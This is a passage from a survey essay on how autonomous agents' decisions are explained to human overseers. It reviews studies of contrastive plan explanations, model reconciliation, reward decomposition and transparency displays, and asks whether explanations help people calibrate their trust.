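The answers come from the tree that drives the agent, so they are faithful, whereas a story composed afterwards might not be. The valuings are the weakest part. The algorithm infers that the agent preferred its own card because the agent took it, so "I preferred it" adds very little. Winikoff notes that the tree could also record how each option affects the things the agent values, which would allow a more precise reason. The answers also contain nothing from SAT's third level. A belief in the tree either holds or doesn't, so if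 Ann's absence were only a guess, the explanation would present it with the same certainty as everything else.

### How people responded

Winikoff then tested such answers on people recruited online. Each participant saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Of 161 responses, Winikoff excluded 12 from people who failed both attention checks, 18 from people who failed one, and 27 in which two measures of the same person's trust disagreed too much. This left 104 responses, about 35 in each group.

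Every participant read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Each scenario described the situation and what the system did, followed by the explanation if there was one. Participants then rated their trust and said whether the system had done what it should. After each system's third scenario, they also completed a longer trust questionnaire, scored out of five. At the end, all three groups compared the full and contrastive explanations for each scenario and said which they preferred.

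Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones for both systems, with median scores of 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone. Both medians for full explanations were lower, at 3.0 and 3.17. Winikoff is inconsistent about which of these two scores belongs to which system, switching them between one passage and another.

Without an explanation, the medians were 3.33 and 3.5, and neither type of explanation differed significantly from that. In the third and fourth scenarios, people who read full explanations were significantly less likely than those who read none to believe the system had acted correctly. Contrastive explanations had no such effect.

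Other results varied by scenario. In the first two scenarios, people given contrastive explanations were more confident that the system was right than people given full ones, and in the second they also felt that they understood it better. Ratings of the explanations' quality and level of detail didn't differ in any scenario. Participants preferred contrastive explanations in the first two scenarios and had no clear preference in the last two. In the third and fourth, they preferred full explanations, even though reading them had lowered belief that the system was right.

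The evidence for some of these differences is weak. The result for understanding only just reached significance, in one scenario out of six. If the six tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time. The evidence on trust is stronger for the robot than for the drone. Trust in each system also correlated with general trust in technology (0.52 for the robot and 0.38 for the drone), so the ratings probably partly reflected the person rather than the system.

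Even the group without explanations had most of the relevant information from the scenarios, so the results don't show that explanations are useless. Participants read that the cook had no mixer, then that the robot mixed by hand, and could work out the reason, but the overseer of a real agent often can't. Winikoff mentions an earlier study in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations. The researchers suspected that the explanations repeated what people already knew.

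Winikoff guesses that long or complicated explanations lower trust, and the wording of the explanations makes this plausible. For example, when the robot took ingredients from the cupboard, its full explanation included both "I have not collected everything I need" and "I want to collect everything I need". In the last two scenarios, the drone had agreed to deliver supplies, but its full explanation mentioned a task to guide the first responder. Anyone who noticed this mismatch had another fair reason to trust the drone less. The mismatch can't explain the robot's scores, or those for the fourth scenario, where guiding a responder was the task.

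### Trust in a system that was right

Winikoff treats both systems as trustworthy, and none of the scenarios was meant to show a mistake. A participant might still have objected to the drone in the fourth scenario, which left to recharge after agreeing to guide a responder. If both systems did deserve trust, higher trust was an improvement, and the doubts that full explanations raised were misplaced.

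But the study included no wrong actions for people to reject, so it can't show whether that trust was calibrated. Contrastive explanations may have helped people recognise good actions, or may only have made them more willing to accept any action.

A test of calibration would need scenarios in which the system is wrong, and the result might depend on where the mistake was. Suppose the pancake robot mixes by hand although there is a mixer on the counter. Its contrastive explanation, "because I do not have a mixer", states only the false belief, so an overseer who can see the counter should catch it. In the full explanation, the same belief follows two remarks about wanting to make pancakes and may be easier to miss. Now suppose the coffee agent believes that Ann is out when she is at her desk. The full answer includes this belief, so an overseer who has just walked past her office would notice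 the mistake. The two-factor answer about the cards is true but does not mention Ann, so it would not reveal the mistake.

### The wrong foil

Participants may have preferred full explanations in the third scenario because of the choice of foil, as Winikoff suggests. The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the foil was flipping it by throwing it. The contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula". Participants who had never thought of throwing the pancake were more likely to wonder why the robot flipped it at that moment, and they learned from the full explanation that the first side was ready.

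The same thing seems to have happened with the drone that went to recharge. Most people would want to know why it did that instead of guiding the responder, and the obvious answer is that its battery was low. But the algorithm's foil was charging the battery there and then, so the explanation was that the drone "was not at the charging station", with no mention of the low battery. The preference for full explanations was statistically strongest in this scenario.

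Such an answer can be faithful and still mislead. Someone who takes the reasons at face value might expect the drone to head for the charger whenever it isn't already there, and the robot to flip a pancake whenever it has a spatula. Langley and colleagues' prediction test would reveal both misunderstandings, but a trust rating might not.

Winikoff proposes letting users name the foil themselves. Stating the foil in the answer would also help, which four of the six contrastive explanations failed to do. But the drone's explanation did say "instead of charging the battery", and people still preferred the full explanation, so a reader may recognise that the foil is the wrong one and still not get the answer they wanted.

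Naming a foil is easiest when something has clearly gone wrong. Winikoff cites a driving study in which contrastive explanations didn't improve understanding more than ordinary "why" explanations did, but made people significantly better at assigning responsibility for a collision or near miss. After a crash, people know to ask why the car didn't brake. But an overseer who sees the coffee agent set off for the kitchen has no reason to ask about Ann, and will learn that the agent wrongly believes she is out only if the display already shows that belief.

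## How are explanations produced for agents that plan or learn from reward?

Winikoff's algorithm takes the coffee agent's reasons from the goal-plan tree that also drives its behaviour. Many planners and learning agents have no such tree. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions, usually an efficient one, from the present situation to a goal, and it outputs only that sequence. An agent that learned from reward may have only a network that scores the available actions. Explaining either one requires extra computation, such as planning again under different conditions or running a simulation, and the explanation can be no better than that computation.

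### Forcing the alternative into the plan

One way to explain an agent's choice is to work out what would have happened if it had chosen differently. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that drove down road A. If another route would have taken longer, the explanation is that the vehicle took road A to save time.

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) turn this reasoning into a procedure in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*. They first showed plans to 15 people and collected 168 questions. About 90% were contrastive questions about particular decisions. The participants most often asked why the plan included some action at all (75 questions).

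The procedure starts with a planning problem, its plan and a user's question. A program turns the foil (the alternative raised in the question) into a constraint, adds it to the problem and runs the same planner again. It checks that the new plan also works in the original problem, then shows the two plans side by side with their costs. The user can accept either plan or ask another question.

In their example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry have to move two pallets. Jerry carries both while Tom prepares the shelves, and the job takes 20.003 units of time. A user sees that Tom stops at the second pallet early on and asks why Tom doesn't load it. The program adds a goal condition that can be met only if Tom loads that pallet, and the new plan takes 23.502 units. This is about 3.5 units longer, and the user can see why in the new plan. Only one robot can occupy a location at a time,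 so Jerry waits about 11 units for Tom to clear the shelf where the first pallet belongs.

The user and the planner must share names for actions and objects, and the answer doesn't cover how the planner searched. That omission matters because planners often miss the best plan. When Krarup and colleagues generated questions automatically, some foils led to better plans than the original. One crate-stacking plan fell from about 256 units to 171. A foil may also look worse than it is because the planner didn't find a good way to include it, and this error is harder to notice. In 86 of 840 constrained problems, the planner found no plan in the time allowed.

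How long the plan takes also depends on how the program words the constraint. Suppose the user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, which neither pallet needs. If the constraint only requires Tom to set up the shelf, the planner can have Tom do this and then carry on as before, which takes 23.004 units. If the action also has to contribute to the goal, the plan takes 29.003 units. A user who sees only one of these figures could easily misjudge the suggestion.

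Krarup and colleagues tested the system on 20 volunteers. Those who saw the differences between plans highlighted gave a median satisfaction rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for those who saw the plans without highlighting. Both groups received alternative plans, so the study tested only the effect of highlighting. The very small p-value they report seems to come from treating each person's several ratings as independent.

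*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets people ask a planner questions in ordinary language. A language model translates the question, a separate algorithm finds the smallest sets of goals that can't be met together, and the language model writes the answer. For example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but can't do both of the last two. If the plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, the system suggests cancelling the match.

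In a test with 131 people, those who used the language model rated the explanations as significantly more helpful than did those who chose questions from a fixed list. Their plans were hardly better, averaging 20.8 out of 27 against 20.5. The language model interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly, but Fouilhé and colleagues didn't measure whether its summaries of the answers were correct. A summary that left out one of the conflicts would be unfaithful even if the algorithm had found them all.

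### Correcting the person's model

Model reconciliation aims to identify which of the user's beliefs led them to expect a different plan. A comparison of costs doesn't identify that belief. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: Moving Beyond Explanation as Soliloquy* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as a starting situation, a goal, and a set of actions with their requirements, effects and costs. The robot plans with its model, M_R, while the user judges the plan by a different model, M_H.

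Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π according to model M, or infinity if the plan doesn't work there, and let C*(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan. The robot's plan needs explaining when

C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R), but C(π, M_H) > C*(M_H).

The explanation is the smallest set of corrections to the human's model of the planning problem that makes the agent's plan optimal in the corrected model. Every correction must agree with the agent's own model.

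The toy example is a wheeled robot called Fetch that has to carry a block across a room. It must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so its plan has four actions: pick up, tuck, move and put down. The user knows none of these facts and expects the same plan without the tuck. If every action costs 1, the possible single corrections to the user's beliefs have the following effects.

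| Correction | Cheapest plan the user now expects | The robot's plan in the user's model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Costs 4, so not the cheapest |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | 4 | Costs 4, so among the cheapest |
| Moving requires a lowered torso | 4, using a separate crouch | Fails, because tucking doesn't lower the torso |
| Tucking also lowers the torso | 3 | Costs 4, so not the cheapest |

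"Moving requires a tucked arm" is therefore the smallest explanation. But if the user later learns that the torso must be down too, they will expect a separate crouch, and the robot's plan will look wrong again. Giving the two corrections about the torso together would keep the plan optimal whatever else the user learned. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation with this property monotonic.

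The search can be slow. In one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds when the models differed in three ways and nearly two hours when they differed in ten. There may also be several equally small explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value them differently. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans, since no algorithm can always find them for systems that mix continuous and discrete change.

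The method also assumes that the robot has an accurate model of the person's beliefs, and that the person can find the optimal plan as well as the planner can. A more serious problem for oversight is that the corrections only move the person towards the robot's model. If that model wrongly shows rubble blocking a corridor, "the corridor is blocked" faithfully explains the robot's detour but gives the overseer a false belief. An overseer who knows the corridor is clear could catch the mistake, but the basic method gives them no way to correct it.

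In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tried the method in a mock search-and-rescue mission. They first asked 22 people to explain a robot's routes to a teammate by correcting the teammate's outdated map. Most people told to be brief gave a minimal explanation, while the others mostly listed every difference.

Another 27 people then played the commander and judged whether each route was the best one or merely workable. Those who asked for an explanation usually judged correctly, and most participants said their trust in the robot had risen. Participants were told they would lose 400 points for accepting an unworkable route, but every route was workable, so the study can't show whether the explanations would have helped anyone reject a bad one.

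*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot whose explanations users can dispute. The system doesn't need a full model of the user. When someone asks why the robot can't do something, a language model checks whether the object is in the robot's model, whether the action is possible after all, whether the robot has located the object, and whether the action has an unmet requirement. For example, the robot may explain that it can't open a drawer because its model lists the drawer as already open. The user can reply that it's closed, and the system changes the robot's model. This helps when the user is right, but a mistaken user can cause the system to replace correct information with false information.

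### Movement that reveals its goal

A robot can also avoid the need for an explanation by doing what people expect, but this can mean choosing a worse plan. In the search-and-rescue study, the routes that looked best on the commander's map had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's own best routes. People's expectations are easier to identify for physical movement because, as Chakraborti and colleagues note, simple rules such as taking the shortest path often cover them.

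Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish movement that people expect from movement that reveals its goal. Predictable motion matches what an observer expects when they already know the goal. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it early. In their model,

P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−cost of the path)

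P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−cost so far − cheapest cost from here to the goal) ÷ exp(−cheapest cost from the start to the goal).

The most predictable path is the most efficient one. A path's legibility is the probability an observer assigns to the true goal, averaged over the whole movement with more weight on the early part.

To see how the two conflict, suppose a robot hand starts at (0, 0) and reaches for a cup on the right at (1, 4), with another cup on the left at (−1, 4). Cost is distance, and an observer initially considers both cups equally likely. Halfway along the straight path, at (0.5, 2), the hand is 2.06 from the right cup and 2.50 from the left, so the observer gives the right cup a probability of 61%. If the hand swings out through (1.5, 2) instead, the distances are 2.06 and 3.20, and the probability rises to 76%. But this path is 4.56 long, compared with 4.12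 for the straight one, so someone who already knew which cup the robot was reaching for would consider the longer path about two thirds as likely.

Dragan and colleagues' experiments with people supported the prediction that legibility and predictability can conflict. Their formulas assume that observers expect efficient movement and know the possible goals. If the robot is reaching for something the observer hasn't thought of, even a very legible movement will suggest the wrong goal. An overseer with a stop button would probably prefer the wider swing because it gives them more time to act, but neither path explains why the robot is reaching for the cup.

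### Splitting up the expected reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward the agent can expect if it follows its policy from there, with later rewards counting for less. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a first and then following the policy:

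Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here E is the average over what might happen, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, rewards of 8 at the first and third steps are together worth 8 + 0.81 × 8 = 14.48.

A single Q-value doesn't show what the agent expects to gain. Reward decomposition, which Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, credit to Juozapaitis and colleagues, splits it by type of reward. Amitai, Septon and Amir use a simulated highway where a car earns points for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. The network has a separate output for each type, and the user sees the results as bars. With invented numbers, a choice might look like this:

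| Expected reward from | Move right | Speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | 20 | 12 |
| Driving fast | 3 | 6 |
| Right-hand lane | 18 | 14 |
| Total | 41 | 32 |

The car moves right because the expected gains of 8 points from changing lanes and 4 from being in the right-hand lane outweigh the 3 points it loses on speed.

This requires a reward that divides into parts people understand, and an agent whose training kept those parts separate. The bars accurately show the scores that decide the action, but those scores are predictions and can be wrong. The bars can also leave out something important. The cars in the study lost points for crashing, but the display had no bar for collisions, so users couldn't see how much the risk of a crash had influenced a choice. In an earlier experiment that Amitai and colleagues describe, reward bars significantly improved people's understanding of a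 game-playing agent only when shown with maps of what the agent attended to.

### Choosing which situations to show

Reward bars explain one decision at a time, and no overseer can watch hundreds of runs. A policy summary instead shows how the agent acts in a few selected situations. One common method selects the states where the choice of action matters most, measured by the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions. On a clear road, those Q-values might be 41 and 40, a gap of only 1. Behind a braking lorry they might be 41 and 6, a gap of 35, so the summary would include that situation.

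The summary shows real behaviour, but the agent's estimates determine which behaviour the overseer sees. If the agent hasn't learned that ice is dangerous, it may score every action on an icy road about the same, and the summary will leave out the situation the overseer should worry about. Sampling states at random would avoid this bias, but most of the sample would be uneventful driving.

### Showing what another action would have led to

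Amitai and colleagues' method, COViz, compares the agent's action with one it didn't take. At each state in a simulated run, the program saves the state, makes the agent take its second-best action, and lets it follow its normal policy for a few more steps (seven in all in their study). The program then returns to the saved state and continues the real run. In the study, the agent drives a simulated car, and the user sees a video of the real run with a red rectangle moving along the path the car would have taken.

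To choose which comparisons to show, the program calculates

importance = |V(state after the real path) − V(state after the alternative path)|.

If the car would end up in a state worth 40 by changing lanes and 28 by staying put, the importance is 12.

COViz needs a simulator that can return to any earlier state, and it assumes that the user is interested in the second-best action. A user who wondered why the car didn't brake might instead see what would have happened if it had sped up. Changing a single action may also have little effect, because the agent can often return to its original path straight away. The videos show what the agent's policy leads to, but the agent didn't necessarily predict either outcome when it acted, and the user has to infer why it chose its action.

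In the first of two tests, Amitai and colleagues asked people which of two rewards a car weighted more heavily. Each of the 115 people left after exclusions had seen one kind of explanation. In the second test, 49 people saw three kinds.

| Share of correct answers | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 0.31 | not tested |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
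| COViz and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

In both tests, participants did significantly better with COViz and reward bars together than with either alone. They always used the combination last in the second test, so practice may have helped there, but it can't explain the result of the first. The scores for each method alone are harder to interpret, because Amitai and colleagues describe them as better than guessing, but someone choosing at random between two rewards would be right half the time.

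People didn't prefer the explanation that helped them most. In the second test, 53% ranked the combination last, and 57% ranked COViz first. In the first test, the summary-only group had the highest average satisfaction and the fewest correct answers, although the differences in satisfaction weren't significant. A developer who chose between these displays by satisfaction alone could easily pick one that helps people less.

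### Finding causes by simulating other futures

A self-driving car reacts to other drivers, so an explanation of its behaviour may have to include what they did. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a system that produces such explanations. CEMA needs only a model that can simulate how traffic might develop, not a ready-made diagram of what causes what.

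*Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations* (Gyevnar, 2024) illustrates CEMA with a car that changes lanes after another vehicle cuts in and slows down. When a passenger asks why, CEMA goes back to a point before the lane change and simulates many ways the traffic could have developed from there. It records whether the car changes lanes in each simulation, then ranks features of the simulated worlds by how strongly they correlate with the lane change.

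Suppose CEMA simulates 100 futures, and the vehicle in front slows down in 50 of them. The car changes lanes in 45 of those 50 and in 5 of the other 50, which gives a correlation of 0.8. A vehicle far behind speeds up in half the futures, and the car changes lanes in 26 of those and 24 of the other 50, a correlation of 0.04. CEMA would therefore cite the slow vehicle and ignore the one behind. It can rank the car's purposes in the same way, so its full answer would be that changing lanes was faster because the vehicle in front was slower.

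The correlations depend on the simulator. If the simulated sensors never fail, CEMA can't identify a sensor fault as the cause of a swerve, and will probably cite whatever else correlates with swerving. Two events that always occur together in the simulations will look equally important, even if the car reacts to only one of them.

CEMA found the right causes in four driving scenarios, even with many irrelevant vehicles present. In a study with 200 people, participants rated its explanations at least as highly for correctness and relevance as explanations written by other people. Gyevnar and colleagues also report a positive effect on trust in autonomous vehicles. But Gyevnar writes that the aim is for people to know when not to trust the system, and leaves that problem to future work.

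### Inferring intentions from behaviour

An overseer may have no access to an agent's planner, rewards or simulator. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, describes a method that needs only a record of what the agent did. An analyst divides the recorded situations into a limited number of states, then counts how often the agent takes each action in each state and where it leads:

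P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a).

The analyst also lists desires the agent might have. Each desire, such as stopping at a stop sign, consists of an action and the states where that action would fulfil it. The agent's intention to fulfil desire d, I_d(s), is the probability that it will reach one of those states from state s and take the action. The method calculates this by adding up the probabilities of all the paths that end that way.

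Suppose a car approaching a stop sign brakes 80% of the time. When it brakes, it stops 90% of the time, and it never stops without braking. Its intention to stop is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. Suppose another car on an icy road always brakes, but braking works only 72% of the time. Its intention is also 0.72, although it is doing everything it can to stop.

Montese is working on separating these cases by calculating the highest intention the agent could reach if it always chose the best action. This "potential intention" is 0.9 for the first car, so its choices account for part of the shortfall. It is 0.72 for the second car, so the ice accounts for all of that car's shortfall. An overseer would want to correct the first car's policy but keep the second car off icy roads.

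Montese and colleagues have applied the basic method to real driving data, where it can also identify undesirable behaviour such as ignoring stop signs. Montese reports no test of whether the explanations help people. The current work aims to explain how an agent ranks several intentions, such as when a car abandons a lane change to avoid a collision.

The method can show that an agent behaves as if it had a certain desire, but the analyst chooses which desires to consider. For example, a car might brake because of a faulty sensor when the analyst has considered only the desires to avoid collisions and obey signs. The explanation may well attribute the stop to one of those desires, which would make the fault look like careful driving to an overseer.

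## Do explanations help overseers accept right actions and reject wrong ones?

An experiment can answer this question only if the agent is sometimes wrong and people can refuse its advice. Winikoff's study met neither condition. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) met both, using a simulated robot that scouts buildings ahead of a human teammate. The team searches eight buildings per mission. The robot scans each one for gunmen and for chemical or similar weapons, then declares it safe or dangerous. The person then chooses whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear takes about 30 seconds each to put on and take off. Entering a dangerous building without it is fatal, and the team must restart the mission.

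### A robot that reports from its own model

The robot has to infer danger from a weapons sensor, a camera and a microphone, any of which can be wrong. It therefore plans with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model that keeps a probability for everything the agent can't see. Suppose a building has a 50% chance of containing gunmen, and the camera misses gunmen 30% of the time but never reports any who aren't there. If the camera detects no gunmen, the probability that the building contains them falls to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.50), or about 23%. The robot then estimates how each declaration would affect its teammate's safety and the length of the search, and chooses the one with the highest expected reward.

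Each part of this model can fill in a sentence template, so the robot can report how confident it is, what its sensors detected, how often they fail, what will probably happen to its teammate, or how it weighs safety against time. Wang and colleagues tested the first two, confidence and sensor findings. One group read the robot's conclusion followed by a sentence such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment." Another read the conclusion and each sensor's findings, such as a friendly conversation picked up by the microphone. A third read only the conclusion.

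The researchers analysed data from 140 people, who each completed three missions with one version of the robot. About half had a robot whose faulty camera sometimes missed gunmen.

| Robot with a faulty camera | Conclusion only | With confidence | With sensor findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
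| Missions completed | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| Right recommendations followed (estimate) | 78% | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (estimate) | 43% | 72% | 67% |

The last two rows are calculated from the published averages, assuming the robot was wrong in one decision out of six, the error rate that Wang and colleagues give. In the first column, for example, people followed 74.2% of recommendations and were correct 71.9% of the time. The difference of 2.3 points is the share of decisions in which they followed wrong advice minus the share in which they rejected it. Those two shares add up to the robot's error rate of 16.7%, so they must be about 9.5% and 7.2%. People therefore rejected about 43% of the wrong recommendations (7.2 out of 16.7).

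Someone who followed every recommendation would have been correct about 83% of the time. People who saw only the conclusion did worse than that, and people who saw either explanation did better. They accepted more of the right advice and rejected more of the wrong advice. Overseers need to do both, but few later experiments have found that explanations help with both.

The explanations probably worked because they differed between good and bad advice. When the camera missed gunmen, the microphone might still pick up unfriendly voices, and the conflict lowered the robot's confidence. A confidence percentage also let people weigh the danger against the time they could lose. If starting again takes ten minutes and putting on the gear takes one, the gear is worth wearing whenever the chance of danger is above one in ten. "Safe, 78% confident" leaves a 22% chance of danger, which is a good reason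 to wear it.

Trust ratings would have been misleading. People who saw confidence explanations trusted the faulty robot almost as much as a version that was never wrong (6.15 against 6.18). They also said they understood how it made decisions, although a percentage couldn't have shown them that, or that the camera was broken. For the robot that was always right, neither explanation made a significant difference, and people who saw its confidence still rejected about 12% of its correct declarations.

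The setting favoured the explanations in some ways. Participants found out whether the robot was right as soon as they entered a building, and its errors all had the same cause, so participants could learn to recognise a bad recommendation.

### What other experiments on transparency found

The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) covers 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. In six of them, people responded to an agent's proposals, such as a plan for defending a base with unmanned vehicles. Most of the studies that measured accuracy found that people with fuller displays accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones. None of the six found that fuller displays increased workload, and the effect on speed was inconsistent.

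In five experiments, people supervised an agent and took over when necessary. The review found moderately positive results for performance and situation awareness in these experiments, with some exceptions. In the remaining six, people only watched, for example while a car drove itself. These six show little about oversight because participants had nothing to accept or reject.

Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other people with no expertise in the task, and samples ranged from 10 to 176. Van de Merwe and colleagues also could not pool the results because statistical reporting differed between experiments. In a later experiment with 34 ship navigators, described in the thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not workload. The review of the 17 experiments found none in which transparency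 made decisions less accurate. However, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites an earlier vehicle-management experiment in which more transparency led to fewer correct rejections and lower sensitivity.

### Choosing a vehicle with an unreliable adviser

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have repeated one such task many times. A participant chooses between two uninhabited vehicles for a mission. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, and the importance of each score varies by mission. Conditions on the route, such as rain, change the scores. A program called the Recommender suggests one vehicle, and the participant accepts the suggestion or picks the other.

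The basic display shows how much importance the Recommender gives each score. The full display adds bars for the scores the Recommender calculated, with a symbol and a number for every route condition it considered. When the advice is wrong, the screen shows the reason, which is either a missing symbol or a number that doesn't match the one on the map. The researchers also put harmless errors into 10% of the missions with correct advice, so that nobody could do well by rejecting the advice whenever they saw an error.

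In the 2024 study, 131 students each completed 100 missions with the basic display and 100 with the full one. The Recommender was right 75% of the time. With the full display, students accepted more of the right advice, decided faster and reported less workload. Their sensitivity (ability to tell right advice from wrong) also increased, but they did not reject a larger share of the wrong advice, and they leaned more towards agreeing.

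About half of the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, after learning in training that these labels meant 90% and 60%. The labels affected their decisions, but overall they did no better than students without them. When the Recommender was somewhat confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice. When it was highly confident, they rejected less of both, and the two effects cancelled out.

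Even perfect use of these labels would have helped little. Advice that is right 60% of the time is still more likely to be right than wrong, so the label alone never justifies rejecting it. For an ideal decision-maker with a d′ (sensitivity) of 1.5, the labels would raise the share of correct decisions only from 82.5% to 84.7%. Labels can help more when they distinguish more sharply between right and wrong advice. In McGuirl and Sarter's study of pilots, described in the 2024 paper, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability, though some rejected all low-confidence advice, including the quarter that was right.

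The increased tendency to agree also appeared when *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) combined the group's six experiments comparing the two displays. On average, the full display improved the hit rate, sensitivity, speed, workload and trust, but not the correct rejection rate. The gain can also be small. In one of the six experiments, the hit rate rose from 0.88 to 0.92, which means that people accepted one or two more of the 40 correct recommendations they received over 50 missions.

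*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar result with a different kind of advice. Adding explanations in ordinary language increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the experiment found no evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. If an adviser is usually right, people can increase their appropriate reliance just by agreeing with it more often.

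### Convoys and control rooms

Extra information can also make people check less. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. In the first experiment, participants had information about the current route but not the suggested one. They were less complacent (less likely to go along with a bad suggestion) when the agent gave its reasons. Complacency rose again when the researchers added information that left the situation ambiguous. Performance also fell, and trust was less well calibrated.

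In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. The agent's reasons now had little effect on complacency, and results depended more on individual differences. Ambiguous information again seemed to encourage complacency. Participants made faster but worse decisions, which suggests that they gave up on the extra information.

Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear control-room simulator. In the first two, the automation controlled individual components, and the more transparent displays showed its activity beside the relevant component. According to van de Merwe and colleagues' review, crews with these displays responded faster, noticed more deviations, achieved more of their goals and found the work less demanding. In the second experiment,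 crews also had better situation awareness when spoken messages identified the cause of a failure as well as the failed equipment.

The third experiment was closer to overseeing an autonomous agent. The automation carried out whole procedures, such as starting the plant from cold, while separate screens showed its current step, its past and planned actions, and any alerts. These screens didn't improve goal achievement, workload or situation awareness. Crews with the screens also detected fewer deviations and verified less information.

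Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about assuming that transparency works for agents. But the third experiment differed from the others in two ways: the automation did more, and the information about it was on separate screens. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that crews may have struggled to watch the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the new screens may have drawn too much of their attention. The same information might have worked better on the displays the crews already used.

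### Teams of people and AI

Explanations made no clear difference across a much larger set of studies. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured how well people, an AI system and the two together did the same task. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Neither explanations nor confidence information significantly changed the results.

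What did change them was whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better alone, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the better one. When the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three figures from each of two tasks that used the same experimental design:

| Share correct | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
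|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This would be a serious problem for oversight, because people often delegate work to an agent because it does the work better than they do. But in most of the tasks, the person and the AI each had to make the whole decision. An overseer may know something the agent doesn't, such as whether the family in the aquarium task lived in Washington State, and can be useful without being better at the whole task.

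The same researchers have since automated this analysis and restricted it to generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and again finds that human-AI combinations outperform people alone but not the better of the two alone. This time, studies in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people alone. The paper doesn't report a similar association for gains over the better of the two.

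This new result may not mean that explanations help people catch errors, because a combined score can rise even when people miss more errors. The finding is also exploratory, and the studies with explanations may have differed from the others in ways that affected performance.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a reason why explanations so often fail. In their account, people choose whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the costs and benefits of doing so against those of simply relying on the AI. A simple version is that an overseer will check an action if

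p × r × L > k.

Here p is how likely the overseer thinks the action is to be wrong, r is the chance that checking would reveal the error, L is what the overseer would lose by letting the error through, and k is the time and effort checking takes.

Suppose an agent that buys tickets gets one purchase in 20 wrong, and each mistake costs the user $40. Explanations would have quite different effects in the following invented cases.

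| Case | Value of checking (p × r × L) | Cost (k) | Does the user check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation; the user redoes the search | 0.05 × 0.9 × $40 = $1.80 | $3.00 | No |
| A short note marks the price as an estimate | 0.05 × 0.6 × $40 = $1.20 | $0.50 | Yes |
| The same fact is buried in a long report | 0.05 × 0.6 × $40 = $1.20 | $2.00 | No |
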